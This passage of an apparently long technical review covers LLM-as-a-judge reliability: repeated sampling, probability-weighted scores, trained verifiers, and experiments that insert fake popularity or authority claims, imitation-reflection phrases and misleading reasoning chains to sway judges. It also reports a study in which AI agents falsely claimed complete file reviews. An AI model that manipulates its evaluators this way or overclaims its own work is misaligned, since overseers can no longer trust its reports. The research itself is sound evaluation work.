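Now suppose the company can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless answers, or 10 in this set. If the judge doesn't reason, the company can raise the threshold to 0.9 and still catch 500 harmful answers, a recall of 50%. With reasoning, the 50 harmless answers at the top of the scale get the same score as the 900 harmful ones, so no threshold separates them. The company could flag a random fifth of that group to stay within its limit, but it would then catch only 180 harmful answers, a recall of 18%.

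The strict limit matters because harmful answers are rare. If 1% of a million answers are harmful, the reasoning judge at a threshold of 0.5 catches 9,000 and raises 49,500 false alarms. The non-reasoning judge at a threshold of 0.9 catches 5,000 and raises 9,900 false alarms. A team that has to review every flagged answer by hand might reasonably prefer the second judge, even though the first is more accurate on the balanced set.

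In this example, the reasoning judge is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Averaging its scores from several separate traces could bring back scores in the middle of the scale, but only if its false alarms vary from one trace to the next. Yang, Hou and Yang's results for Qwen3 judges suggest that the false alarms often would not vary.

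## Repeated-sampling studies: asking one judge many times

A verdict is stable if the judge repeats it when asked again, and accurate if it matches a trusted label. Stability is easy to study because researchers can measure it without labels, but they sometimes report it as though it were accuracy.

Agreement between repeated calls is not a sign of accuracy on items the judge usually gets wrong. With two possible verdicts, two calls on the same item agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², where p is again the chance that one verdict is right. This probability is 0.905 whether p is 0.95 or 0.05, so a judge that is almost always wrong about an item looks as stable as one that is almost always right.

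### How many calls it takes for a verdict to settle

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, to compare each of the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times. Yagubyan prompted them for a single label (A, B or tie) at temperature 1.0. The pairs were deliberately close in quality, and both sides averaged above 9 when the judges scored the answers separately out of 10.

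Yagubyan's main measure is the flip rate, the share of a question's 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.6%, but the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, so a minority of questions produced most of the flips. Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials and counted how often their majority verdict matched the majority of all 50. A single trial matched 86.6% of the time, roughly 100% minus the average flip rate.

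| Questions | Average flip rate | Trials needed to match 90% of the time | Trials needed to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with few flips | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with many flips | 23.6% | 15 | More than 50 |

The paper's abstract suggests that 15 trials bring the less stable questions to 95%, but the detailed results show that 15 trials bring them only to 90%. Some of those questions would need far more than 50 trials. If a judge picks one answer about 54% of the time, as GPT-4o-mini did on two questions, a majority vote needs about 420 trials to select that answer with 95% probability. The 54–46 split would tell a developer more than the majority answer would.

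Part of the flip rate comes from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan changed at random between trials. Lowering the temperature to 0 reduced the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but on one question GPT-4.1-mini still departed from its most common verdict half the time. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to small irregularities in how the provider runs the model, but a judge that always chose the first answer would produce the same pattern.

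Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of the 29 questions, but the paper uses "A" both for the answer shown first and for the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote. The flip rates measure stability only if A always means GPT-4o-mini's answer, and in that case the judge may have preferred its own writing.

### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

Yagubyan's study has no correctness labels, yet it describes a flip rate of 13.6% as 13.6 "incorrect outcomes" per 100 questions. A verdict that differs from the judge's majority may be the right one. On one question, GPT-4o-mini chose A in all 50 trials and GPT-4.1-mini chose B in 45 of 50. Both judges were stable, but if the question has a right answer, at least one was wrong. Their majority verdicts differed on 7 of the 29 questions. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also changed the majority in 5 of 20 tests,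 so a stable majority may depend on the prompt's wording.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* measured stability and agreement with people on the same data. The researchers had each judge compare about 500 pairs of chatbot answers three times, showing the answers in both orders each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model running at temperature 0, gave the same verdict all three times on every pair. Its Cohen's kappa with the human votes was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. More votes from this judge could not have raised that figure, because its verdicts never changed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave three identical verdicts on 80.7% of pairs, but its kappa was only 0.05.

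Each pair had one vote from one user, so some of the disagreement is noise among the voters. This noise affects the kappa values, but a judge can still give the same verdict most of the time while barely agreeing with the people whose votes it is supposed to predict.

The distinction also matters when a judge's labels become the findings of a study. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that were asked to review sets of files reported honestly on what they had read. A program determined which files each agent had opened. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent had skipped at least one file. For those runs, Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the report admitted the gap, left it out or falsely claimed a complete review. It put 409 runs in the last group.

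Repeated calls can show how many of those 409 labels depend on chance, but they help much less in deciding whether a phrase like "I reviewed the repository" amounts to a claim to have read every file. A judge that interprets the phrase too strictly is likely to do so on every call, so its verdicts would all agree but still be wrong.

### What voting adds to accuracy

Peng and colleagues built RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items, to measure judges' accuracy. Each item has a long output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output meets the criterion. Some outputs are research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens, and others are full records of a coding agent's work averaging about 49,000. A judge may have to check every tool call in such a record to answer one yes/no question.

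They tested voting with each of six judges on a fifth of the benchmark, at a temperature of 1. All six judges reasoned before each verdict, so the experiment measures what repetition adds to reasoning. The table gives the change in score, in points, compared with a single verdict.

| Judge | Coding, 3 votes | Coding, 5 votes | Coding, 9 votes | Research, 3 votes | Research, 9 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
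| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 | +0.2 | +0.3 |

No judge gained more than about a point on the research reports. Gains were larger on coding, where five of the six judges improved. Seed 2.0 Pro, whose overall coding score varied least between runs, gained the least of those five.

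The judge's instructions and the number of criteria per call mattered more than voting. When Peng and colleagues told the judge to accept a criterion only if the output met it explicitly and completely, the coding score rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B but fell by 9.2 for Kimi K2.6. Such large shifts suggest that these judges were consistently too lenient or too strict, which voting does not correct. Checking five criteria in one call instead of one at a time lowered Kimi K2.6's coding score by 19.7 points, while five votes gained it only 3.0. A developer who can make extra calls should therefore give each criterion its own call before repeating any of them.

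### Items the judge usually gets wrong

GPT-OSS-120B is the only judge whose coding score fell with more votes. To explain the fall, Peng and colleagues divided the coding items by how often the judge was right over nine runs. It was right in most runs on 80.2% of items and wrong in most runs on the other 19.8%. In the first group, accuracy approached 100% with more votes. In the second, it fell from 10.5% with one vote to 6.5% with three, 4.4% with five, 2.4% with seven and 0% with nine.

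The majority-vote formula predicts this pattern, but some of it follows from how Peng and colleagues formed the groups. They used the same nine runs to sort the items and to measure the effect of voting. An item went into the second group because most of its nine verdicts were wrong, so a nine-vote majority had to score 0% there and 100% in the first group. Sorting also misplaces some items by chance, since a judge with p = 0.6 on an item will be wrong in most of nine runs 26.7% of the time.

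The starting figure of 10.5% is better evidence. If the judge had been guessing (p = 0.5) on every item in the second group, and the items had landed there through bad luck, a single verdict would be right about 36% of the time in those same nine runs. The actual figure is much lower, so GPT-OSS-120B gets many of these items wrong almost every time. Some of these apparent errors may come from wrong labels, since two independent groups of annotators agreed on only 90.4% of items before Peng and colleagues settled the differences. A cleaner test would sort the items with one set of runs and measure voting on another.

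The split explains less of the 3.6-point fall than it seems to. Nine votes get every item in the first group right, so accuracy can fall only in the second group, which makes up 19.8% of items. One vote was right on 10.5% of that group, so plain accuracy can fall by at most 19.8% × 10.5%, or 2.1 points.

The rest has to come from the scoring. Peng and colleagues average the judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets with its accuracy on criteria it fails, then average the results over four categories. This stops a judge from scoring well by always answering yes, but it gives great weight to a few items. The test had about 170 coding items, and if it kept the proportions of the full benchmark, the smallest category contained about three failed criteria. A changed verdict on one of them would move the overall score by around four points, so changed verdicts on very few items could have caused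 the fall.

### Repeating an item or judging a new one

A developer comparing two systems needs the right overall winner and can tolerate errors on individual items. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* tested how many verdicts, each on a different question, are needed to identify the winner, using its 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference. For each pair, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts and recorded the smallest size at which at least 95% of samples favoured the same system as the full set of human votes.

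Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each needed only 25 verdicts to reach the human direction on 22 of the 23 pairs. On the remaining pair, neither reached it at any sample size tested. Eight pairs took 50 or more human votes, even though the researchers had used those same votes to define the right direction. These two judges were evidently less noisy than individual voters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed to reach the human direction on six pairs, fewer than Opus 5.5 and far fewer than GPT-6 Luna.

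The researchers registered this analysis before collecting the verdicts, but they dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results. The comparison cannot show whether reasoning helped. Haiku and Luna had results at opposite ends of the range, though both ran with reasoning off. Opus and Sonnet reasoned at low effort.

When more questions are available, judging a new one usually reduces noise more than repeating an old one. If a developer judges n items k times each, the variance of the average score is

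(B + W/k)/n,

where B is the variance between items and W is the variance between repeated verdicts on the same item. In Yagubyan's scoring trials, B made up 55.3% of the total and W 44.7%. Taking those shares as an example, 100 calls on 100 different items give a variance of 0.010 on a scale where a single score has a variance of 1. The same 100 calls on 20 items, five times each, give 0.032, and the standard error is about 1.8 times as large. Repeats make more sense when the developer has run out of items or needs the right verdict on a particular one, for example to decide which answer a user sees.

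### Using the judge's probabilities instead of repeated calls

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it produces one. When a judge is about to give a score, these include a probability for each possible score. The usual method keeps only the most likely score. A developer with access to the probabilities can instead average the possible scores, weighting each by its probability.

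Suppose a judge scores two answers separately and gives them these probabilities:

| | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Most likely score | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 7 | 7.3 |
| Answer B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 7 | 6.8 |

The most likely score is 7 for both answers, so the usual method reports a tie. Majority voting over many sampled scores would also give 7 for both. The mean for A is 0.10 × 6 + 0.50 × 7 + 0.40 × 8 = 7.3, which is higher than the mean for B. Averaging sampled scores would take about a dozen samples per answer to put A ahead 95% of the time, whereas the probabilities give the exact means after one call per answer.

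*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods using GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The judges scored answers one at a time, scored them in pairs or named the better of two, with and without writing a brief explanation first. The test items came from RewardBench and from MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of conversations with human preferences. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same four judges and the same items.

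In single-answer scoring, nearly all the benefit of using the mean score came from breaking ties. When GPT-4o scored answers without an explanation, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 84.0% with the most likely score to 88.0% with the mean. The most likely scores tied on 17% of pairs, and using the mean gave the right answer on 72% of those. A tie counts as half correct, so breaking ties accounts for about 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained. For Llama-3.1-8B, it accounts for about 6.7 of 7.1 points. On a finer scale, from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely scores still tied on 20% of pairs.

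Probabilities also help when a developer combines calls. Suppose a judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better with the answers in one order and 40% in the other. The two verdicts cancel out, but the probabilities average 65% in favour of A. Averaging the probabilities over both orders before picking the top option raised Llama-3.1-8B's RewardBench accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% when it chose between "better", "equal" and "worse".

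### How an explanation can narrow the probabilities

In 30 of 40 comparisons across the scoring formats, judges using the mean score did better when they weren't asked for an explanation first. For single-answer scoring on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 points with the most likely score. Most of that gain came from the small judges. With the mean, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 72.7% to 79.3%, while GPT-4o rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%.

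Wang and colleagues attribute this to the judge putting most of its probability on one score once it has written an argument for it, so that its probabilities no longer show how close the decision was. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score distribution on RewardBench was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. With an explanation, the mean is almost the same as the most likely score, so using the mean adds little.

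Narrowing did not always lower accuracy. When judges only named the better answer, explanations also narrowed Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities, but its accuracy on RewardBench was higher with an explanation (74.2%) than without one (68.6%). All three small judges did better with explanations in this format. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers directly is hard enough for a small judge that reasoning helps more than the lost detail hurts.

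Wang and colleagues' judges also wrote short explanations, and none was a reasoning model. This probably explains why their results differ from those of Jayarao and colleagues, who found that long traces greatly improved small judges on mathematics and code. On the same RewardBench category, a brief explanation lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 81.9% to 70.2% when the model scored answers one at a time and Wang and colleagues used the mean score.

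Repeated sampling may recover some of the uncertainty lost when a judge reasons before scoring. Suppose half of a judge's traces conclude that an answer deserves an 8 and the other half a 6. After any one trace, the judge puts almost all the probability on one score, so the mean is close to either 8 or 6. It takes several traces to see that the judge's average is 7. Wang and colleagues used one trace per judgment, so their results do not show whether averaging several traces from a reasoning judge would beat using the probabilities from a single call to a non-reasoning judge.

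## Experiments with misleading reasoning in the judged text

Voting cannot correct an error that a judge makes on every call, and the text of a candidate answer can cause such errors. Suppose a candidate answer to the bookstore problem gives the same wrong total of $295 but adds a remark about how carefully the problem was solved. The remark should not affect the verdict.

Researchers test whether misleading reasoning affects a judge by adding or altering text that looks like reasoning, without changing whether the candidate answers are correct, and comparing the verdicts. They measure how far accuracy falls and how many verdicts stay the same. These measures can diverge because some verdicts change by chance and changes in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy figure.

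### False claims of popularity and authority

In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and R1-70B with ordinary models from the same families, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B respectively. R1-70B was built from Llama 3.3 70B. They also tested GPT-4o. Half the datasets contained pairs of answers with preference labels. The other half contained exam questions with ten options each, so the judge was in effect answering the question.

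They began with simpler cues, such as false claims that most people favour the wrong answer or that an expert endorses it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over the four datasets of each type.

| Judge | Reasoning model | Popularity, preference pairs | Popularity, exam questions | Authority, exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | −36.5 | +0.5 | −13.8 |
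| R1-70B | Yes | −27.8 | −3.0 | −19.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | −32.5 | −3.3 | −22.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | −20.5 | −2.3 | −11.3 |
| GPT-4o | No | −7.3 | −1.0 | −6.5 |

Wang, Lou and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are no more robust than non-reasoning models to claims of popularity on preference pairs. But in their figures, each reasoning model lost less accuracy than its non-reasoning counterpart, although GPT-4o, also a non-reasoning model, lost the least. The results for false authority on exam questions were mixed. On preference pairs, false authority barely changed average accuracy and sometimes raised it.

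Small differences in these results mean little because the baselines vary so much. With no cue added, R1-70B scored 37% on the mathematics questions in one experiment and 57% in another.

The DeepSeek judges also tended to prefer whichever answer came last. On preference pairs, DeepSeek-V3 was 34.5 points more accurate when the right answer came second than when it came first. The gap was 11 points for R1 and 5 for R1-70B. Wang, Lou and colleagues suggest that reasoning models learn to trust later text because their training examples put the conclusion after a long deliberation. But V3, which is not a reasoning model, had by far the strongest preference for the last answer.

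### Phrases that imitate reflection

To test their explanation, Wang, Lou and colleagues inserted a short phrase imitating a pause for thought between the two answers. The phrase shifted the DeepSeek judges' verdicts towards the second answer, an effect the researchers call superficial reflection bias. V3 showed a similar pattern, so the effect is not specific to reasoning models.

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to ten reasoning models and seven ordinary ones, using 100 items from each of eight datasets. They reduced the exam questions to two options and always put the wrong answer second. Between the options, they placed a phrase that imitated waiting, thinking aloud or having second thoughts.

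Averaged over the three kinds of phrase, accuracy on preference pairs fell by 7.3 points for ordinary models and 5.1 for reasoning models. On exam questions it fell by 3.5 and 2.6 points. Wang, Tang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that ordinary models are more robust, because those models kept the same verdict more often (80% against 75% on preference pairs, and 88% against 84% on exam questions).

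The lower figures for reasoning models may largely reflect random variation. On the Truthy preference set, reasoning models kept 55% of their verdicts, but their accuracy fell by only 6 points. About 25.5% of verdicts must therefore have changed from right to wrong and 19.5% from wrong to right. A phrase that draws the judge towards the wrong answer cannot explain the changes from wrong to right. All the models ran at a temperature of 0.7, and the experiment did not measure how often verdicts change between runs without the phrase.

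Wang, Tang and colleagues also report that subjective tasks are more vulnerable than factual ones. This result provides little evidence about matters of taste, because one of the "subjective" datasets, Truthy, has labels that rank answers by factual accuracy, and another compares computer programs.

### Shallow and deeper-looking arguments

In a second experiment, Wang, Tang and colleagues placed a fabricated argument for the wrong answer after both options. The shallow version was a single sentence vaguely appealing to expert or popular opinion. The deeper-looking version gave several steps of analysis, and the reflective version was written as if the writer had started with one view and then reconsidered it. The table shows accuracy in percent on Truthy and on the chemistry questions.

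| Judge | Truthy, shallow | Truthy, deeper | Truthy, reflective | Chemistry, shallow | Chemistry, deeper | Chemistry, reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 42 | 51 | 14 | 7 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39 | 62 | 52 | 37 | 35 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39 | 69 | 56 | 80 | 84 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 67 | 68 | 55 | 73 | 74 |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 80 | 70 | 58 | 63 | 64 |
| All 7 ordinary models | 49 | 60 | 56 | 42 | 43 | 39 |
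| All 10 reasoning models | 44 | 60 | 53 | 55 | 59 | 58 |

Of the three versions, the shallow argument did clearly the most harm on Truthy. On chemistry, all three did similar harm on average, and the reflective one was slightly the worst for ordinary models. The shallow argument is hard to distinguish from a false claim of popularity or authority, so its effect may have little to do with reasoning. A longer argument may do less harm because a judge can find a fault in one of its steps.

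Without any added text, ordinary models scored 65% on Truthy and 78% on chemistry, and reasoning models scored 63% and 76%. Those baselines come from the experiment with phrases, where the wrong answer always came second, whereas here the order was random, but the falls on chemistry are probably too large to be explained by answer order. Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong answer at least 86% of the time, far more often than it would have by guessing. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 resisted the same arguments well, but GPT-5 did not.

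### Warnings, examples and self-reflection

Both studies tried to protect judges by changing the prompt. Wang, Lou and colleagues tested a system prompt that warned of specific biases, five worked examples, and a general instruction to check for bias. They tested these against the other cues but not against imitated reflection.

Claims of popularity lowered average accuracy on Truthy from 64% to 47%. The warning raised it by 19 points, the examples by 27 and self-reflection by 10. On chemistry, false authority lowered accuracy by 16 points, and the three methods raised it by 14, 12 and 16 points respectively. None of them reduced the effect of position much.

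The examples raised accuracy on Truthy to 74%, ten points above the score without any misleading claim, so at least part of the gain must come from something other than resistance to the claim. Neither study tested its prompts on unaltered items, which would have shown how much the prompts improve judging in general.

Wang, Tang and colleagues tested a warning and a self-reflection prompt as defenses against phrases that imitate reflection. On chemistry, the two prompts raised reasoning models' accuracy by 4 to 10 points, while ordinary models' results ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8. On Truthy, the prompts brought little consistent benefit, and self-reflection lowered reasoning models' average accuracy by 8 points for one kind of phrase.

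That loss came entirely from OpenAI's o1-mini, which fell from 99% to 20%. The other nine reasoning models averaged about 65% both with and without the self-reflection prompt. The 99% score is suspicious because other judges scored between 34% and 78%. The right answer always came first, so o1-mini could have reached 99% by choosing the first option nearly every time.

### Showing the judge a full reasoning chain

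Reasoning models produce long chains of reasoning whenever they answer a question, and a developer has to decide whether the judge should see them. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, used these chains instead of fabricated arguments and had judges assess the same answers with and without the chains. The judges said whether they were certain that each answer was correct, without writing any reasoning of their own.

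A reasoning chain can contain useful evidence. In one example, a model answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the reference answer was 1957. In its chain, the model noted that some sources gave 1957 for the first import, then dismissed them. A judge that read the chain could see both the model's hesitation and the better answer.

The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted on 500 factual questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Tu and colleagues report accepted wrong answers as a share of all answers, so each figure here is their number divided by the share of answers that were wrong.

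| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, chain hidden | Qwen3-8B's answers, chain shown | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, chain hidden | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, chain shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 92 | 34 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 86 | 23 | 91 |
| Qwen3-14B | 50 | 81 | 30 | 93 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 17 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 18 | 94 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 12 | 63 |

With Qwen3-8B's chains, the weak judges accepted many more wrong answers. DeepSeek and Claude accepted far fewer, but they also rejected more right answers. Claude rejected 9% of right answers without the chain and 44% with it. Its overall accuracy still rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, because 77% of the answers were wrong. If right answers as a group had counted as much as wrong ones, Claude's accuracy would have fallen from 81% to 74% and GPT-4o's from 79% to 77%, and only DeepSeek's would have risen, from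 73% to 76%. The evidence that strong judges made good use of the chains is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall scores.

DeepSeek-V3.1's reasoning chains misled every judge, including DeepSeek. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 51.6% and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's chains look plausible and well structured even when wrong. They did not measure those qualities, so some other difference between the two models' chains could be responsible.

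The judges ranked differently on mathematics problems. The test set had 70 right and 70 wrong answers by Qwen3-8B. Showing the reasoning chain raised the number of wrong answers accepted from 37 to 59 for Qwen3-8B as a judge, from 1 to 6 for GPT-4o, and from 58 to 61 for DeepSeek, one of the supposedly strong judges. It lowered the number from 49 to 38 for Claude.

Tu and colleagues also edited Qwen3-8B's chains to see which features mattered. When they put four true but irrelevant statements at the start, the judges accepted fewer answers overall, right and wrong combined. The acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek. About 45% of the answers were right, so DeepSeek rejected almost every right answer. The same statements usually did less harm at the end of the chain. Making the statements false lowered acceptance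 further for most judges, but adding more false statements had no consistent effect.

Irrelevant statements in a candidate's reasoning do not make its answer less likely to be true, but a judge might reasonably trust the candidate less for including them. The experiment shows that judges respond to how coherent the reasoning looks, which is a poor guide to correctness when a model can write a coherent argument for a wrong answer.

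### Whether the judge's own thinking protects it

Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant cues and found that thinking made a small judge's verdicts more consistent. Feng and colleagues found that most judges became less consistent without a written rationale. The smaller losses that claims of popularity caused in R1 and R1-70B fit these findings. Jayarao and colleagues' result is better evidence than the lower consistency that Wang, Tang and colleagues report, because it comes from comparing the same model with and without thinking.

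Text that imitates reasoning may still mislead a judge more than other cues do, because the judge can copy it into its own reasoning. In one of Wang, Tang and colleagues' examples, DeepSeek-R1 repeated a false claim about expert opinion, wrote that it needed to think for itself, and then gave reasons why the experts were probably right. They chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how often it happens. Laddha and colleagues described a similar failure, in which a judge followed a candidate's plausible steps to a wrong answer.

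*Gaming the Judge* (2026) reports that changing an AI agent's stated reasoning, while keeping its actions the same, made judges approve more failed tasks. In its experiments, giving the judges more compute reduced this problem but did not remove it.

A developer who cares only about the final answer can hide the reasoning chain from the judge, but the judge may then reject more correct answers. When Tu and colleagues hid DeepSeek's chains on school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o rejected 34% of the correct answers, compared with 2% when it saw the chains. A judge might avoid many of these errors by writing out its own solution, but Tu and colleagues did not let their judges do this.

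The chain can't be hidden from a judge that has to assess the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a paper from Amazon, reports that single judges, even frontier models, are poor at finding defects in long reasoning traces. A panel of open models that discussed their verdicts did better, at 8% to 16% of the cost of a frontier judge.

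## Training experiments: judges taught to reason first

Most of the experiments so far used a general-purpose model as the judge and changed its prompt or settings. A developer can also train a model specifically to judge. Training tends to improve a judge whether or not it reasons, so a fair test of reasoning needs a second judge trained on the same examples to give its verdict without reasoning first.

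### What a number-only verifier cannot do

The usual way to train a verifier for mathematics is to turn a language model into a classifier. The classifier reads a problem x and a candidate solution y and produces a number z, which a formula converts into a score between 0 and 1:

r(x, y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training minimizes a loss of −log r for correct solutions and −log(1 − r) for incorrect ones, where r is the score. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the solution is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong.

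The classifier computes the score in a single pass, so it can't first write out its own solution or a line-by-line check of the one it is scoring. It also gives the same solution the same score every time, so repeated calls add no information.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, give the example of a word problem about Tim, who cancels a $60 cable package. He replaces it with Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% off when bought together. He saves $34. The candidate solution used $10 as the price of the pair instead of each service, which made the pair $8 after the discount and the savings $42. A verifier that output only a score gave this solution 0.999. A verifier that reasoned first calculated that the pair cost $16 and gave the solution 0.0015.

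### How a generative verifier produces a score

The simplest generative verifier reads the problem and the solution, followed by the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Training teaches it to produce the right word, and its score is the probability it gives to "Yes":

r = P(Yes | x, y).

Since the verdict is now ordinary text, the same model can also learn to write solutions. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues train on both tasks together by minimising

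L = L_verify + λ · L_solve.

L_verify measures how poorly the model predicts the correct verdicts, L_solve measures how poorly it predicts known correct solutions, and λ sets the balance between them. Adding solutions improved verification on every task tested, but adding too many made it worse.

The reasoning version writes a rationale v before it answers, so its score becomes P(Yes | x, y, v). Different rationales can lead to different scores, so the verifier samples K of them and averages:

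r = (1/K) · Σ P(Yes | x, y, vᵢ), summed over i from 1 to K.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues use K = 32 and call the method majority voting, but it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. In this invented example with K = 4, candidate A is correct and candidate B contains an error that the first rationale misses.

| | Rationale 1 | Rationale 2 | Rationale 3 | Rationale 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
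| Candidate A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Candidate B | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.29 |

The system would choose B if it used only the first rationale, but it chooses A when it uses all four. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that writing an explanation pushes most of a judge's probability onto one score. Averaging over several rationales can restore some of the lost uncertainty, provided the rationales reach different conclusions.

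The verifier also needs example rationales to learn from. A program wrote them for word puzzles, and Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote them for school mathematics. The researchers kept only the Gemini rationales that ended in the correct verdict, but this filter is weak by itself because a model that guesses between yes and no is right half the time. They therefore gave Gemini a correct solution to use while writing, which made the resulting verifier considerably better. The verifier is not given that solution when it judges.

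### What the rationales added

In best-of-N selection, the reasoning verifier raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3% on two word puzzles and from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. These figures date from 2024 and come from verifiers with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

The starting figures are probably the accuracy of a single answer with no verifier. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues report a similar rise on abstract algebra, from 37.9% to 53.5%, and their detailed results confirm that 37.9% is the accuracy of a single answer. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having many candidates to choose from. The table separates this effect from the verifier's effect on mathematics questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

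| Subject | Single answer | Number-only verifier | Reasoning verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

On abstract algebra, selection with a number-only verifier accounts for 12.1 of the 15.6 points gained, and reasoning adds the other 3.5. Reasoning helped more in the harder subjects, even though both verifiers had trained only on school mathematics. On competition problems, the number-only verifier needed 6.4 times as many candidates as the reasoning verifier to reach the same accuracy, but that comparison leaves out the 32 rationales the reasoning verifier wrote for each candidate.

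The simple yes/no version did about as well as the number-only verifier or slightly better. Replacing the score with a word therefore made little difference, and most of the gain came with the rationales. But the rationales also gave the verifier more to learn from, because a rationale written with access to the correct solution can show which line is wrong and what it should have been, whereas a number shows only that the solution is wrong.

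### Learning from the verdict alone

Reinforcement learning requires only items with a known correct verdict, whereas imitation requires rationales to copy. The judge writes several reasoning traces for the same item, each ending in a verdict, and a program compares each verdict with the label. Training then makes the tokens in traces that reached the correct verdict more likely and those in the other traces less likely.

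A common method for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each trace with the others for the same item. If R is the reward for one trace, the size of the adjustment depends on

A = (R − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group).

Suppose a judge writes four traces and earns +1 for each right verdict and −1 for each wrong one. If three verdicts are right, the average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. Each right trace gets an advantage of A = 0.58, and the wrong one gets −1.73. A further penalty usually keeps the model from drifting too far from where it started.

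This reward does not score the reasoning itself. Training reinforces a habit, such as solving the problem before reading the candidates, if traces with that habit reach the right verdict more often than traces without it. It also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right verdict, so some methods reward the rationale as well.

If all four verdicts are right or all four are wrong, A is zero and the item provides no training signal. When p = 0.05, four traces include both right and wrong verdicts only about 19% of the time. Items that the judge almost always gets wrong therefore provide little direct training signal, and voting cannot fix them either. The judge can still improve on them if training on other items helps.

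### DeepSeek-GRM: criteria before scores

Replies to requests for advice, unlike answers to math problems, may need to be judged by different criteria each time. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), Liu, Wang and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters, to write its own criteria. It states principles suited to the question, writes a critique of one or more candidate replies based on those principles, and then gives each reply a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

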